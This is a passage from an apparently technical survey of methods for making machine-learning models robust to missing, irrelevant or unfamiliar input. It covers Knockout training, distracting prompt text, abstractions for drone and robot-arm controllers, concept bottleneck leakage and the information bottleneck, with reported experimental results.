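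To see what the network learns, split the input into a visible part V and a part H that the placeholder may replace. The method relies on two conditions. The placeholder must be a value that H never takes, so that the network can't confuse it with real data. The choice of when to hide H must also be random, and so independent of the input and the answer. The examples with H hidden are then a fair sample of all the training examples. Among those with a given visible part v, each answer is as common as it is among all examples with that visible part. A network that fits them well therefore learns

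P(Y|V=v) = Σₕ P(Y|V=v, H=h) P(H=h|V=v).

The right-hand side averages the answers the network would give for each possible value h of the hidden part, weighting each answer by how often that h occurs with v in training.

In the earlier example of cows and camels, suppose an image contains a camel-like shape and its background is hidden. In training, 86% of camel-like shapes appeared on sand, where the chance that the animal was a cow was 0.6%. The other 14% appeared on grass, where the chance was 68%. The weighted average is 10%, so the network predicts "camel". If an engineer instead fills the gap with grass, a network trained only on complete images gives a 68% chance of "cow".

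Nguyen and colleagues recommend a different placeholder for each kind of data. For categorical data, they add an extra category. For a measurement scaled between 0 and 1, they use −1, and for an unbounded measurement, they use a value ten standard deviations from the mean. Impossible pixel values made training unstable, so for images they recommend an all-zero or average image, which real photographs almost never match.

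They tested the method on detecting prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan (T2, ADC and DWI). The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cancers and false alarms. The first method trains one classifier per scan type and averages their outputs. The second trains one network on complete data and fills any gaps with zeros.

| Scans available | Separate classifiers | Zeros only in use | Knockout |
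|---|---|---|---|
| T2 only | 0.212 | 0.432 | 0.639 |
| ADC only | 0.373 | 0.687 | 0.601 |
| DWI only | 0.285 | 0.616 | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.305 | 0.673 | 0.688 |

Knockout helped greatly when only the T2 scan was available and did worse when only the ADC scan was. It did not reduce performance when all three scans were present. The derivation assumes a large network and plenty of training data, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that Knockout may work less well without them.

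The deletions in training should resemble those in deployment, so an engineer who plans to erase whole objects should erase whole objects in training too. Nguyen and colleagues compared two kinds of deletion in a task that identified trees from aerial and street photographs. When only the street view was available, the F1 score was 0.417 with training that hid a whole view and 0.381 with training that hid individual features at random.

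Random deletion in training also teaches the network that a gap carries no information, which isn't always true. If doctors order a scan only for patients who seem ill, a missing scan is evidence of health. Nguyen and colleagues use a second placeholder for such gaps. In a study that forecast Alzheimer's disease, they marked their own random deletions with 10 and measurements that were already missing from the records with −10.

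Knockout also cannot recover what was deleted. If a placeholder covered the coffee robot's vase, the network would average over what occupied that spot in training, usually bare counter.

### Irrelevant text in prompts

Deleting a sentence from a prompt usually leaves ordinary text, so it mostly avoids the problem of the blank patch. The harder part is deciding which sentences are irrelevant. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, cite a 2023 finding by Shi and colleagues that irrelevant information can substantially reduce language models' accuracy in arithmetic reasoning. Also in 2023, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar proposed having the model rewrite the prompt without the irrelevant material, then answer from the rewritten version. However, the model is exposed to the same distractions while rewriting, and if it leaves out a necessary fact, it can't recover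 that fact when answering.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how different sentences affect small open models completing "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" first lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1 on the model's internal scale, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score by 1.8 because it serves as an example of the task, even though it contains no information about Germany. A filter that kept only sentences about Germany would delete this example.

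Kukreja and colleagues also tried blocking irrelevant text inside the model, at the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Stopping about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks. Blocking these heads largely preserved the benefit of useful context, because the model mostly retrieves useful context through other heads.

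How much irrelevant text harms more capable models depends on the kind of text. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro on eleven benchmarks. Its average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document added, to 62.5 with an unrelated chat history, and to 48.0 with text written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested stayed accurate on a four-step deduction with 32 irrelevant rules added. Several made no errors with 128 rules, but one dropped to 65% accuracy with 64.

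Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Lee and colleagues tested one of the same models, gpt-oss-120b. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy fell 2.1 points with the made-up words and 2.9 with a random document. Its average score fell further in Lee and colleagues' tests, from 72.0 to 61.1, mostly because of losses on other benchmarks, such as those for tool use and alignment.

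Stable averages can hide large changes on individual questions. GPT-5.4 lost only 2.1 points overall on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but it lost 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions and improved on others. The worst-affected questions differed almost completely from one model to another. An engineer testing a prompt filter therefore needs to compare answers question by question, with several attempts at each.

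Irrelevant text may lower performance partly by shortening the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compares problems posed alone with the same problems posed after a long extract from Shakespeare or in a conversation about other problems. Zhang and colleagues cite it as showing that long irrelevant context can shorten reasoning and lower performance. In their own tests, asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced the loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

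Training can also help. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, both for identifying the useful information in a noisy prompt and for reaching the right answer. With misleading look-alike text in the prompt, its average score rose from 24.6 to 33.4. The score was 31.5 when they rewarded only right answers and 25.0 when they changed only the prompt.

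## Abstraction: replacing raw detail with a simpler description

With abstraction, the designer decides what the model should receive and leaves out everything else, including distractions nobody foresaw. Redaction requires someone to identify each thing to remove.

A useful description has to keep the information the task requires and look much the same in training and in use. An engineer can check the similarity by training a classifier to tell descriptions from the two settings apart, a method also used to estimate the divergence in the Ben-David bound. Checking that the description keeps enough information is harder, because some information matters only in situations missing from the training data.

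| Description | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map | Distance to each visible surface | Colour, texture and markings |
| Segmentation map | Which listed category each pixel belongs to | Detail within a category, and anything unlisted |
| Keypoints | Positions of a few chosen points | Everything else in the scene |
| Tracked features | How corners and similar points move between frames | Colour, brightness and the identity of objects |
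| Symbols in a text | Relations between quantities | The actual names and numbers |

Depth maps and feature trackers capture whatever is in front of the camera, including new objects. Segmentation maps and keypoints use a fixed set of labels, so a new object appears in them only if it fits one of those labels.

### A drone trained in simulation

In *Deep Drone Acrobatics* (2020), Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues trained a neural network entirely in simulation to fly a four-rotor drone through loops, rolls and flips. They then ran the network on a real drone, with no further training, at accelerations of up to 3g.

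In the simulator, an expert program used the drone's exact position and speed to compute good commands. The network learned to imitate those commands using information that a real drone also has: the planned path, inertial measurements and the camera's view. Because simulated and real images look very different, the network received a simpler description of each image instead of the image itself. A standard vision program found corners in each image, followed them from frame to frame, and described each corner with five numbers: two for position, two for movement, and one for how long the program had followed it. These numbers depend mainly on the shape of the scene and the drone's motion, which a simulator can reproduce better than surface appearance. Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected the inertial readings for sensor bias and aligned them with gravity.

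They support this choice with a mathematical argument. Let M and L be the distributions of observations that a given state of the drone produces in reality and in simulation. The Wasserstein distance W(M,L) is the least average distance by which one would have to move the observations in one distribution to turn it into the other. J is the expected cost of a flight, which grows as the drone strays from the planned path. Then

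J(real) − J(simulated) ≤ C · K · E[W(M,L)].

K limits how sharply the network's commands can change when its input changes, and C is a constant that depends on the network's behaviour in simulation. E averages over the states the real drone passes through. If an abstraction f satisfies W(f(M), f(L)) ≤ W(M,L), applying f can't increase the distance in the bound. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a controller using f has a smaller gap between simulation and reality.

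The condition on f is an assumption. Applying the same edit to both distributions can never raise their total variation distance, but it can raise their Wasserstein distance. Multiplying every pixel value by ten multiplies the Wasserstein distance by ten. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that feature tracks meet the condition because they depend on geometry, but they don't measure the distances. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap, especially since K may differ between two controllers with different inputs. The argument doesn't account for differences between simulated and real motors, and it concerns only the gap, not how well the drone flies. A description that never changes would reduce the distance to zero, but the drone would fly equally badly in both settings.

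*Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023), a later overview, reports that both theory and experiments show that abstraction strongly favours transfer, though the experiments are the better evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues trained one network on raw images and another on feature tracks to fly a Matty Flip, in which the drone turns around and then loops backwards. In the simulator's usual surroundings, the image network succeeded in eight of ten runs and the feature-track network in all ten. When they replaced the background with unfamiliar photographs, the feature-track network still succeeded in every run, while the image network failed in all of them.

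The real drone completed all ten attempts at each of three manoeuvres. However, a network without camera input completed 29 of 30, so these short flights relied mostly on inertial measurements. Camera input matters more in long flights, because inertial errors accumulate. In a simulated sequence of several manoeuvres, success was 95% with feature tracks and 85% without them. Kaufmann and colleagues compared feature tracks with raw images only in simulation, so the real flights don't show how much worse the drone would have flown with raw images.

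### Masks, paths and points for robot arms

Recent work on robot arms uses descriptions that depend on the instruction. *AFFORD2ACT* (Singh, Torshizi and colleagues, 2025) reduced each camera image to 19 points, or 38 numbers. Four points are on the gripper and up to 15 are on the part of the object that matters for the task, such as the handle of a mug. One pretrained model finds that part, a second matches points to the same parts of other objects, and a third tracks the points as they move. The controller receives only the points' positions.

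Singh and colleagues trained a separate keypoint controller for each of six tasks, including pouring and stirring, from 40 demonstrations per task. Average success on a real robot arm was 92% with familiar objects, 84% with new objects of the same kind, 84% with new backgrounds or lighting, and 78% with distractors. In the trials they annotated, the keypoint controller grasped the object 88% of the time, compared with 24% for a controller trained on ordinary colour images.

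The choice of points matters as well as their number. With the number fixed, success was lower when the points were spread over the whole object than when they were on the relevant part. *ATK* (2025) defines a suitable set as the smallest one from which a controller can predict the best action. Finding this set and learning the best action depend on each other, so the paper's method selects the points and trains the controller together.

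Zhang, Memmel and colleagues (2025), in *PEEK*, trained a vision-language model to mark up a robot controller's images. Given an image and an instruction, the model predicts a path for the gripper and a set of relevant points. The system then blacks out everything except small squares around those points and draws the path on top. The controller trains on images marked up in the same way. In a simulated cube-stacking task, it succeeded in 34% of trials with neither paths nor masks, 53% with paths alone, 66% with masks alone and 74% with both.

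Zhang and colleagues also moved a controller from simulation to a real arm on a cluttered table. They gave partial credit for steps such as grasping the right cube. The unaided controller scored zero, as did an earlier method that only draws a path, while PEEK scored 77%. Without clutter, the path-only method scored 82% and PEEK 83%, so the masks helped mainly when there was clutter to hide. Each average covers only 20 trials.

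The paths can also supply knowledge that the controller lacks. One instruction was to give a banana to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, though the controller's robot demonstrations featured no celebrities. PEEK raised the controller's score from 20% to 70% over five trials. The extra information came from the vision-language model's training, not from the image, so the result doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

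*Towards Fine-Grained Object Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that distractors significantly lowered the success of two controllers that used the whole scene, while versions guided by a segmentation of the target were robust to them. In another test, the guided versions succeeded 93.3% and 76.7% of the time.

### Turning a word problem into equations

In text, names and numbers can be surface detail, like colour and texture in images. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to turn a school arithmetic problem into equations before putting in the numbers. Such a problem might read: "Maya picks 12 apples in the morning and 5 more than that in the afternoon. Her brother is 9. How many apples does she pick in all?"

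1. A program replaces the numbers with symbols: in0 = 12, in1 = 5 and in2 = 9.
2. The language model splits the question into smaller ones and answers them in symbols. The afternoon's apples are out0 = in0 + in1, and the total is out1 = in0 + out0.
3. A script extracts the two equations from the model's answer.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and finds that out0 = 17 and out1 = 29.

If Maya picks 1,200 apples in the morning, the language model's input in step 2 stays the same, and the solver returns 2,405. But even with symbols, the model has to work out that in2, the brother's age, is irrelevant.

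Gao and colleagues first trained the models on solutions rewritten in this form, then used reinforcement learning to reward equations that gave the right answer or closely matched the reference equations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the strongest model they tested. The first column of results shows the model with eight worked examples in its prompt, and the second shows it after reinforcement learning on ordinary worked solutions.

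| Problems | Examples in prompt | Ordinary solutions | AbstRaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 |
| Numbers changed | 84.1 | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| Reworded | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
| Distracting condition added | 76.3 | 81.5 | 82.3 |

With AbstRaL, changing the numbers in a problem had almost no effect on the model's accuracy. Compared with training on ordinary solutions, AbstRaL scored 4.2 points lower on the original problems (the loss L) and 3.1 points higher on problems with changed numbers (the gain G). By the earlier rule, L / (L + G), abstraction improves overall accuracy only if more than about 58% of problems have changed numbers. For distracting conditions, the threshold is 84%. The true loss may be smaller, because Gao and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems were in the models' training data, which would inflate the other methods' scores.

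The smallest model tested, with half a billion parameters, had no such trade-off. Compared with prompting with examples, AbstRaL raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 46.7% on the original problems, from 34.8% to 46.7% on versions with changed numbers, and from 22.7% to 36.5% on versions with distracting conditions.

The improvement on problems with distracting conditions comes largely from the answer format, which lists smaller questions and quotes the relevant conditions for each. When Gao and colleagues kept the symbols but removed this format, the larger model's accuracy on these problems fell from 82.3% to 66.8%. On problems with changed numbers, it fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%.

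A simpler description can still be unfamiliar to the model. When Gao and colleagues trained the larger model to write equations with no explanation in words, its accuracy on problems with changed numbers dropped to 67.2%. They suggest that language models learn multi-step reasoning mostly from ordinary prose and rarely from strings of symbols.

### Predicting from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of concepts that people can name, then uses those predictions to choose a label. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "black wings" and "medium-sized", and the label would be the species. An expert can correct a wrong concept before the model chooses the label. If a photograph is too noisy for the model but the expert can still make out the wings, the expert can give that concept the same value it would have for a clear photograph.

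The concept scores often carry information beyond the listed concepts. Suppose the score for "black wings" is usually 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. Both scores mean "yes", but the part of the model that chooses the label can use the second decimal place to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. The predicted score Ĉ gives more information about the label Y than the true concept C does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y).

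*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage using concepts unrelated to the label. The model still classified accurately with continuous concept scores. Rounding each score to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with unrelated concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) uses the same comparison as a diagnostic. If continuous scores predict the label better than rounded ones, the list may contain the wrong concepts. For example, a model might have to distinguish odd digits from even ones using scores for "4" and "5" on data that contain neither.

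Leakage doesn't directly lower accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, so it is easy to miss. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) proposes two scores for it. One measures the excess information that concepts carry about the label, and the other measures the excess they carry about each other. Both scores strongly predict how a model responds when an expert corrects its concepts. But a low score doesn't prove that the concepts determine the label. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image.

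In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) try to reduce leakage by training a model to compress its concept scores. Their objective rewards I(C;Y), the information that the concept scores C carry about the label, and penalises I(X;C), the information they carry about the image. On photographs of birds, the penalty raised a standard model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.6% and cut one measure of leakage from 4.69 to 2.00. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0% on varied everyday objects but barely changed on animals. A network with no concept layer scored 91.9% on the birds, so most of the accuracy gap remained.

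The reason for the improvement is unclear. Galliamov and colleagues found that some ordinary concept models held less information about the image than the penalised versions, even though the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They suggest that ordinary models compress too much and discard useful features, while the penalised ones compress more selectively. But a comparison of six penalty strengths was inconclusive, so the results support the training method more than this explanation.

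### When the vocabulary has no word for something

If a list of concepts for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model restricted to the list will have trouble recognising reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is desirable. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a model with little leakage was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 extra, unnamed values alongside the concepts was 73.3% accurate and predicted the concepts about as well.

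Extra, unnamed values can stop a model from responding to an expert's corrections. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises errors that the model makes in training after all its concepts have been set to their true values. This encourages the model to use the named concepts where they suffice and the unnamed values for the rest. With this penalty, corrections improved the accuracy of several types of model that had not responded to them before.

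The unnamed values can also be unfamiliar, which brings back the original problem. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to the bird photographs and then corrected every concept. With these corrections, a standard concept bottleneck model was as accurate on the noisy photographs as on clean ones. A model that relied on leakage stayed much less accurate, because correcting the concepts did not remove the distorted extra information.

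An alternative, MixCEM, multiplies the extra information for each concept by 1 − H(p), where p is the predicted probability of the concept and H(p) is its uncertainty in bits. It keeps about 92% of the extra information at p = 0.99, about 53% at p = 0.9, and none at p = 0.5. This works only if unfamiliar inputs make the concept predictions uncertain. A model that is confidently wrong about a concept will let the distorted information through.

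A robot can collide with an object that its simplified input leaves out. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) simulated a controller that received only the 3D points belonging to the robot arm and a few selected objects. It put a can in its place in 84% of trials when the path was clear, but in only 7% when there was an obstacle, because the obstacle wasn't one of the selected objects.

Qi and Yang's own method uses the same masks, but as hints. It computes features for every patch of the image and adds a learned marker to those inside a mask, leaving the rest unchanged. It succeeded 86% of the time with a clear path and 83% with the obstacle. The extra information doesn't always help, though. In a simpler task that involved only placing a cube, success was 85% with the filtered 3D points and 54% with the hints.

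A simpler description can also omit a property that the task depends on. In another of Qi and Yang's simulations, a green stove light meant that the robot should take the pot off the stove, and a red light meant that it should put butter in the pot. A depth map would omit the light's colour, and a controller trained to ignore colour altogether would miss it too. A standard controller trained on randomly recoloured images succeeded in 25% of green-light trials and 19% of red-light trials. Qi and Yang's controller, trained with random colours only on the objects it had to handle, succeeded in 88% and 71%. The two controllers also differ in design, so the recolouring may not explain the whole gap.

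### When the input is unfamiliar to the abstractor

Abstraction helps only if the program that produces the description handles unfamiliar scenes better than the controller would, because that program still has to process the raw input. In Singh and colleagues' trials, the most common cause of failure was a poor estimate of which part of the object mattered. In one case, badly placed points led the gripper to collide with a spatula.

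Zhang and colleagues compared their abstractor, PEEK, with one built on a general-purpose object detector. In clutter, the detector often picked out the wrong objects, and it almost always missed the robot's gripper. On a cluttered table, the same controller scored an average of 33% with raw images, 42% with the detector's masks and 73% with PEEK. They trained PEEK on images from 20 robot datasets and other material, and they caution that it can still fail on scenes unlike those in its training data.

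Errors of this kind probably also explain why success with the filtered 3D points fell from 84% to 26% on the can task without an obstacle when Qi and Yang added irrelevant objects to the scene. A perfect filter would have removed those objects. The masks came from the simulator in training, but in use they came from a detector and were sometimes inaccurate.

A faulty description can still resemble those the controller was trained on. If the abstractor places nineteen points on the wrong part of a spatula, the controller still receives nineteen points, so a check for unfamiliar inputs also has to examine the raw image or the abstractor's confidence. Kaufmann and colleagues built some reliability checks into their drone. The tracking program discarded points whose movement didn't fit the camera's motion, and the network received the number of frames for which the program had followed each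 remaining point, as a measure of that point's reliability.

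## Learning how much of the input to keep

An abstraction's designer decides in advance what the model receives. The alternative is to let training decide, by rewarding a network for predicting the label and penalising it for keeping anything else about the input. The best-known form of this trade-off is the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek set out in *The information bottleneck method* (1999). For an input X, a label Y and an encoding Z computed from X, they minimise

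I(Z;X) − β′ I(Z;Y).

I(Z;X) is the number of bits the encoding keeps about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number it keeps about the label. One bit about the label counts as much as β′ bits about the input. At β′ = 0, the best encoding maps every input to the same point. As β′ rises, the encoding becomes more detailed.

The choice of label determines what counts as relevant. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the transcript, the encoder can drop the sound of the speaker's voice. If Y is the speaker's identity, the encoder has to keep the voice but can drop most of the words. In both cases, the encoder tends to merge inputs that imply similar probabilities for the label.

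Later papers often maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) instead. This is the same trade-off with β = 1/β′, so a higher β means more compression. The rest of this section uses β in this sense.

### A loss for training a network

Neither term is practical to compute directly for images, because each requires averaging over every input that could have produced a given encoding. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each term with a bound that a network can compute.

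They start with a noisy encoder. For each input x, a network outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the encoding is

z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε,

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise is necessary because an ordinary network always gives the same encoding for the same input. In such networks I(Z;X) is either constant or infinite, as Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi explain in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), so there is nothing to reduce. Writing the noise as a separate term also lets training adjust μ and σ by the usual gradient methods.

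The information about the label is

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)],

where H(Y) is the label's entropy, which training can't change, and E is an average over the data and the noise. The true probability p(y|z) is unknown, so Alemi and colleagues substitute a second network, the decoder q(y|z). On average, no substitute can assign a higher log probability to the labels than the true distribution does. Therefore

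I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

The information about the input is the average of log p(z|x)/p(z). Here the unknown part is p(z), the overall distribution of encodings. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), usually a standard normal. This can only raise the average, so

I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoding of one input departs from r.

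Combining the two bounds and dropping the constant H(Y) gives the loss, which training minimises over N examples:

J = (1/N) Σₙ { E[−log q(yₙ|zₙ)] + β KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) }.

The first part is the ordinary classification loss. The second adds a penalty for each dimension of the encoding. When r is a standard normal, a dimension with mean 0 and spread 1 has zero penalty, because it is pure noise and gives no information about the input. A dimension with mean 2 and spread 0.1 has a penalty of about 5.5 bits.

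On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this loss reduced the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. Error was lowest when the encoding kept roughly 10 to 100 bits about each image. It rose sharply once the encoding held fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits. These figures measure ordinary accuracy on test images from the same domain as the training images.

Label smoothing is a simpler way to get a similar effect, and it needs no noisy encoder. It replaces the training target "certainly a 7" with, for example, 91% for 7 and 1% for each other digit. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) treats the model's output as Z and proves that label smoothing can reach the best trade-offs between compression and prediction if the model is flexible enough and identical inputs always have the same label.

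Ordinary training can't be relied on to make a network compress its input. Westphal and colleagues recount a dispute about this. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that deep networks first fit their data and then compress it, and that the compression helps explain why they generalise. Saxe and colleagues later found that networks with ReLUs, a common type of unit, generalised well without a compression phase.

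### Which clue goes first

The earlier example of cows and camels shows which clues an encoder drops as the pressure to compress rises. Shape indicates the correct animal 90% of the time. The background does so 95% of the time in training but only 30% in deployment. Suppose the encoder must keep or drop each clue whole. Keeping either clue alone takes one bit, and keeping both takes 1.58 bits rather than two, because they usually agree.

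| Clues kept | Bits about the image | Bits about the label in training | Best choice when β is | Training accuracy | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.58 | 0.83 | below 0.20 | 95% | 30% |
| Background only | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 to 0.71 | 95% | 30% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.53 | never | 90% | 90% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | above 0.71 | 50% | 50% |

As β increases, the encoder drops the shape before the background. Once the encoder has the background, adding the shape takes 0.58 more bits and provides only 0.12 more bits about the label, so the shape isn't worth keeping when β exceeds 0.12/0.58 ≈ 0.20. No value of β produces the classifier that scores 90% in both settings, because the objective favors clues that predict the label well in training, and the unreliable background does so better than the shape.

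Compression would remove a true nuisance even before the shape. If half the photographs of each animal were taken in the morning and half in the afternoon, keeping the time of day would use one bit without improving the predictions. Any β above zero removes that bit, so a later shift in when people take photographs doesn't affect the predictions.

Kudo distinguishes nuisances, which contain no information about the label, from redundant factors, which contain some but add nothing once another factor is known. Compression favors removing both. The background in the example is neither, because the shape is wrong 10% of the time. Using the background as well improves the training predictions, so training favors an encoder that keeps it.

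The result changes if the shape determines the label completely. Keeping only the shape then retains 1 bit of the input and gives the full 1 bit about the label. Keeping the background too retains 1.29 bits but adds no information about the label, and the background alone gives only 0.71 bits about it. Keeping only the shape is therefore best for every β between 0 and 1, and the classifier is always right in both training and deployment.

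### When stable features contain everything about the label

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this contrast as a theorem for linear models. It divides the input into stable features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, and spurious features, whose relation can change. The stable features are fully informative if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once they are known, and partially informative otherwise.

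They compare the bottleneck with invariant risk minimisation, which needs training data from several domains and looks for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every one. If grass meant "cow" 95% of the time in one park and 80% in another, no single probability would be right in both, so the method would reject the background. If the shape were 90% reliable in both parks, the method would keep it.

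When the stable features are fully informative, this requirement isn't enough. Suppose a classifier scores shape and background as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, then adds the shape score to 0.9 times the background score. It labels every training image correctly, in every park, because the shape always outweighs the background. But for a cow in a desert paler than any in training, with a background score of −2, the total is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the classifier answers "camel". Ahuja and colleagues prove that both ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation can fail in this way when spurious features leave their training range. Adding a bottleneck removes the unnecessary weight on the background and guarantees success, provided that a gap separates the classes and the stable features stay within their training range. If the stable features leave that range, no algorithm can guarantee success.

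Gradient descent sometimes removes the weight on the background without a compression penalty, but slowly. In an example with two features, one stable and one a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, training with the penalty cuts the shortcut's weight to 0.001 times the stable feature's weight. After the same amount of training without the penalty, the shortcut's weight is still at least 0.09 times the stable feature's.

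When the stable features are only partially informative, the bottleneck alone fails, as in the table above. For linear regression, Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariant risk minimisation succeeds, with or without a bottleneck, if there are enough training domains and they vary enough. Some problems need both methods, such as when one shortcut is a noisy copy of a stable feature and another is a noisy effect of the label. Invariance then excludes the effect of the label, and compression removes the copy.

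In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues used a simpler penalty than the loss above. They added the variance of the network's output, multiplied by a constant, because a low variance limits the output's entropy. The table gives error rates on two of their artificial classification problems.

| Stable features | Training domains | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | With invariance | With both |
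|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

The bottleneck worked almost perfectly where the theorem predicts it should. Where the stable features were only partially informative, invariance helped more than the bottleneck did, but only with six domains, and results varied widely between runs. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when nobody knows which case applies. The combination can still fail in practice, as the 43% error in the second row shows, perhaps because the two penalties are hard to balance.

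They expect most human-labelled datasets to be fully informative, since someone labelling a photograph of a cow looks at the cow. An exception is a photograph so blurred that the labeller has to guess from the background.

### Robots and unseen objects

For a robot controller, Y is the correct movement, and nothing in the coffee robot's training rewards keeping information about a vase. Compression may therefore give the counter with the vase the same encoding as a bare counter, in which case no check on the encoding could detect that the input is new. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) examines this problem.

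Controllers with small inputs can still work well in new surroundings, as the keypoint controllers of Singh and colleagues did. But pretrained models chose those keypoints, using knowledge of objects that came from outside the demonstrations. A bottleneck trained only on the demonstrations has to learn what to keep without that knowledge.

### How the amount of data changes the preferred clue

Even without a bottleneck, networks tend to prefer simple rules. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model this preference as a different kind of compression, which applies to the learned rule instead of the input. The learner chooses the rule p with the smallest total

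L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a rule based on shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than one based on colour, but saves 0.1 bits per label. With more than 20,000 examples, the shape rule gives the shorter total description. More data therefore helps when the stable rule is more complex but predicts better. It can also do harm by favouring a complex shortcut that predicts better still. In the cow example, more data won't lead the model to use shape, because the background predicts the training labels better and is probably also simpler to recognise.

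Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that each had a colour and a small watermark. Networks had to tell whether a digit was below or above 5. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. The watermarks predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one experiment, and from digit shape to watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Training on less data can therefore sometimes make a network more robust. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate set of features, whereas the real networks shifted gradually from one to another.

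### Recovering weak signals

A bottleneck can also discard a weak signal that is stable. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, attribute this to the uniform penalty in Alemi and colleagues' loss function. A subtle feature and random noise both appear as small variations in the input, so a penalty strong enough to remove the noise often removes the feature too.

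Their method keeps the discarded material and searches it again:

1. One encoder extracts a compact set of task features from the input.
2. Another encoder captures what is left over, with much weaker compression.
3. A third network tries to tell real pairs of task features and leftovers from shuffled pairs. The encoders learn to make this impossible, which pushes the two parts towards independence.
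4. A further layer takes the leftovers as its input and extracts any useful features that remain.
5. The final prediction uses the features from both layers.

The contest in step 3 requires no domain labels, unlike the adversarial methods that remove information about which domain an input came from.

Ning and colleagues measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With 30 training examples for predicting the strength of concrete, their method scored 0.53, the standard variational bottleneck 0.27, and an ordinary network 0.21. With 500 examples the order reversed, and their method scored 0.83, the standard bottleneck 0.88, and the ordinary network 0.89. Removing the second layer hurt performance more than any other ablation, which supports the idea that the first layer discards useful features.

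They also predicted the strength of new cement mixes from 60 older formulations. The scores were 0.90 for their method, 0.80 for an earlier method that tries to retain more features, 0.62 for the variational bottleneck, and −1.56 for an ordinary network. There were only nine new mixes, so the differences between the better methods are uncertain.

A model can recover a weak signal without relying on it, because the second layer also selects features by how well they predict the training labels. In the cow example, the second layer could recover the discarded shape, but a classifier that has both shape and background still uses the background whenever the two indicate different labels.

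### Anchoring the encoding to text

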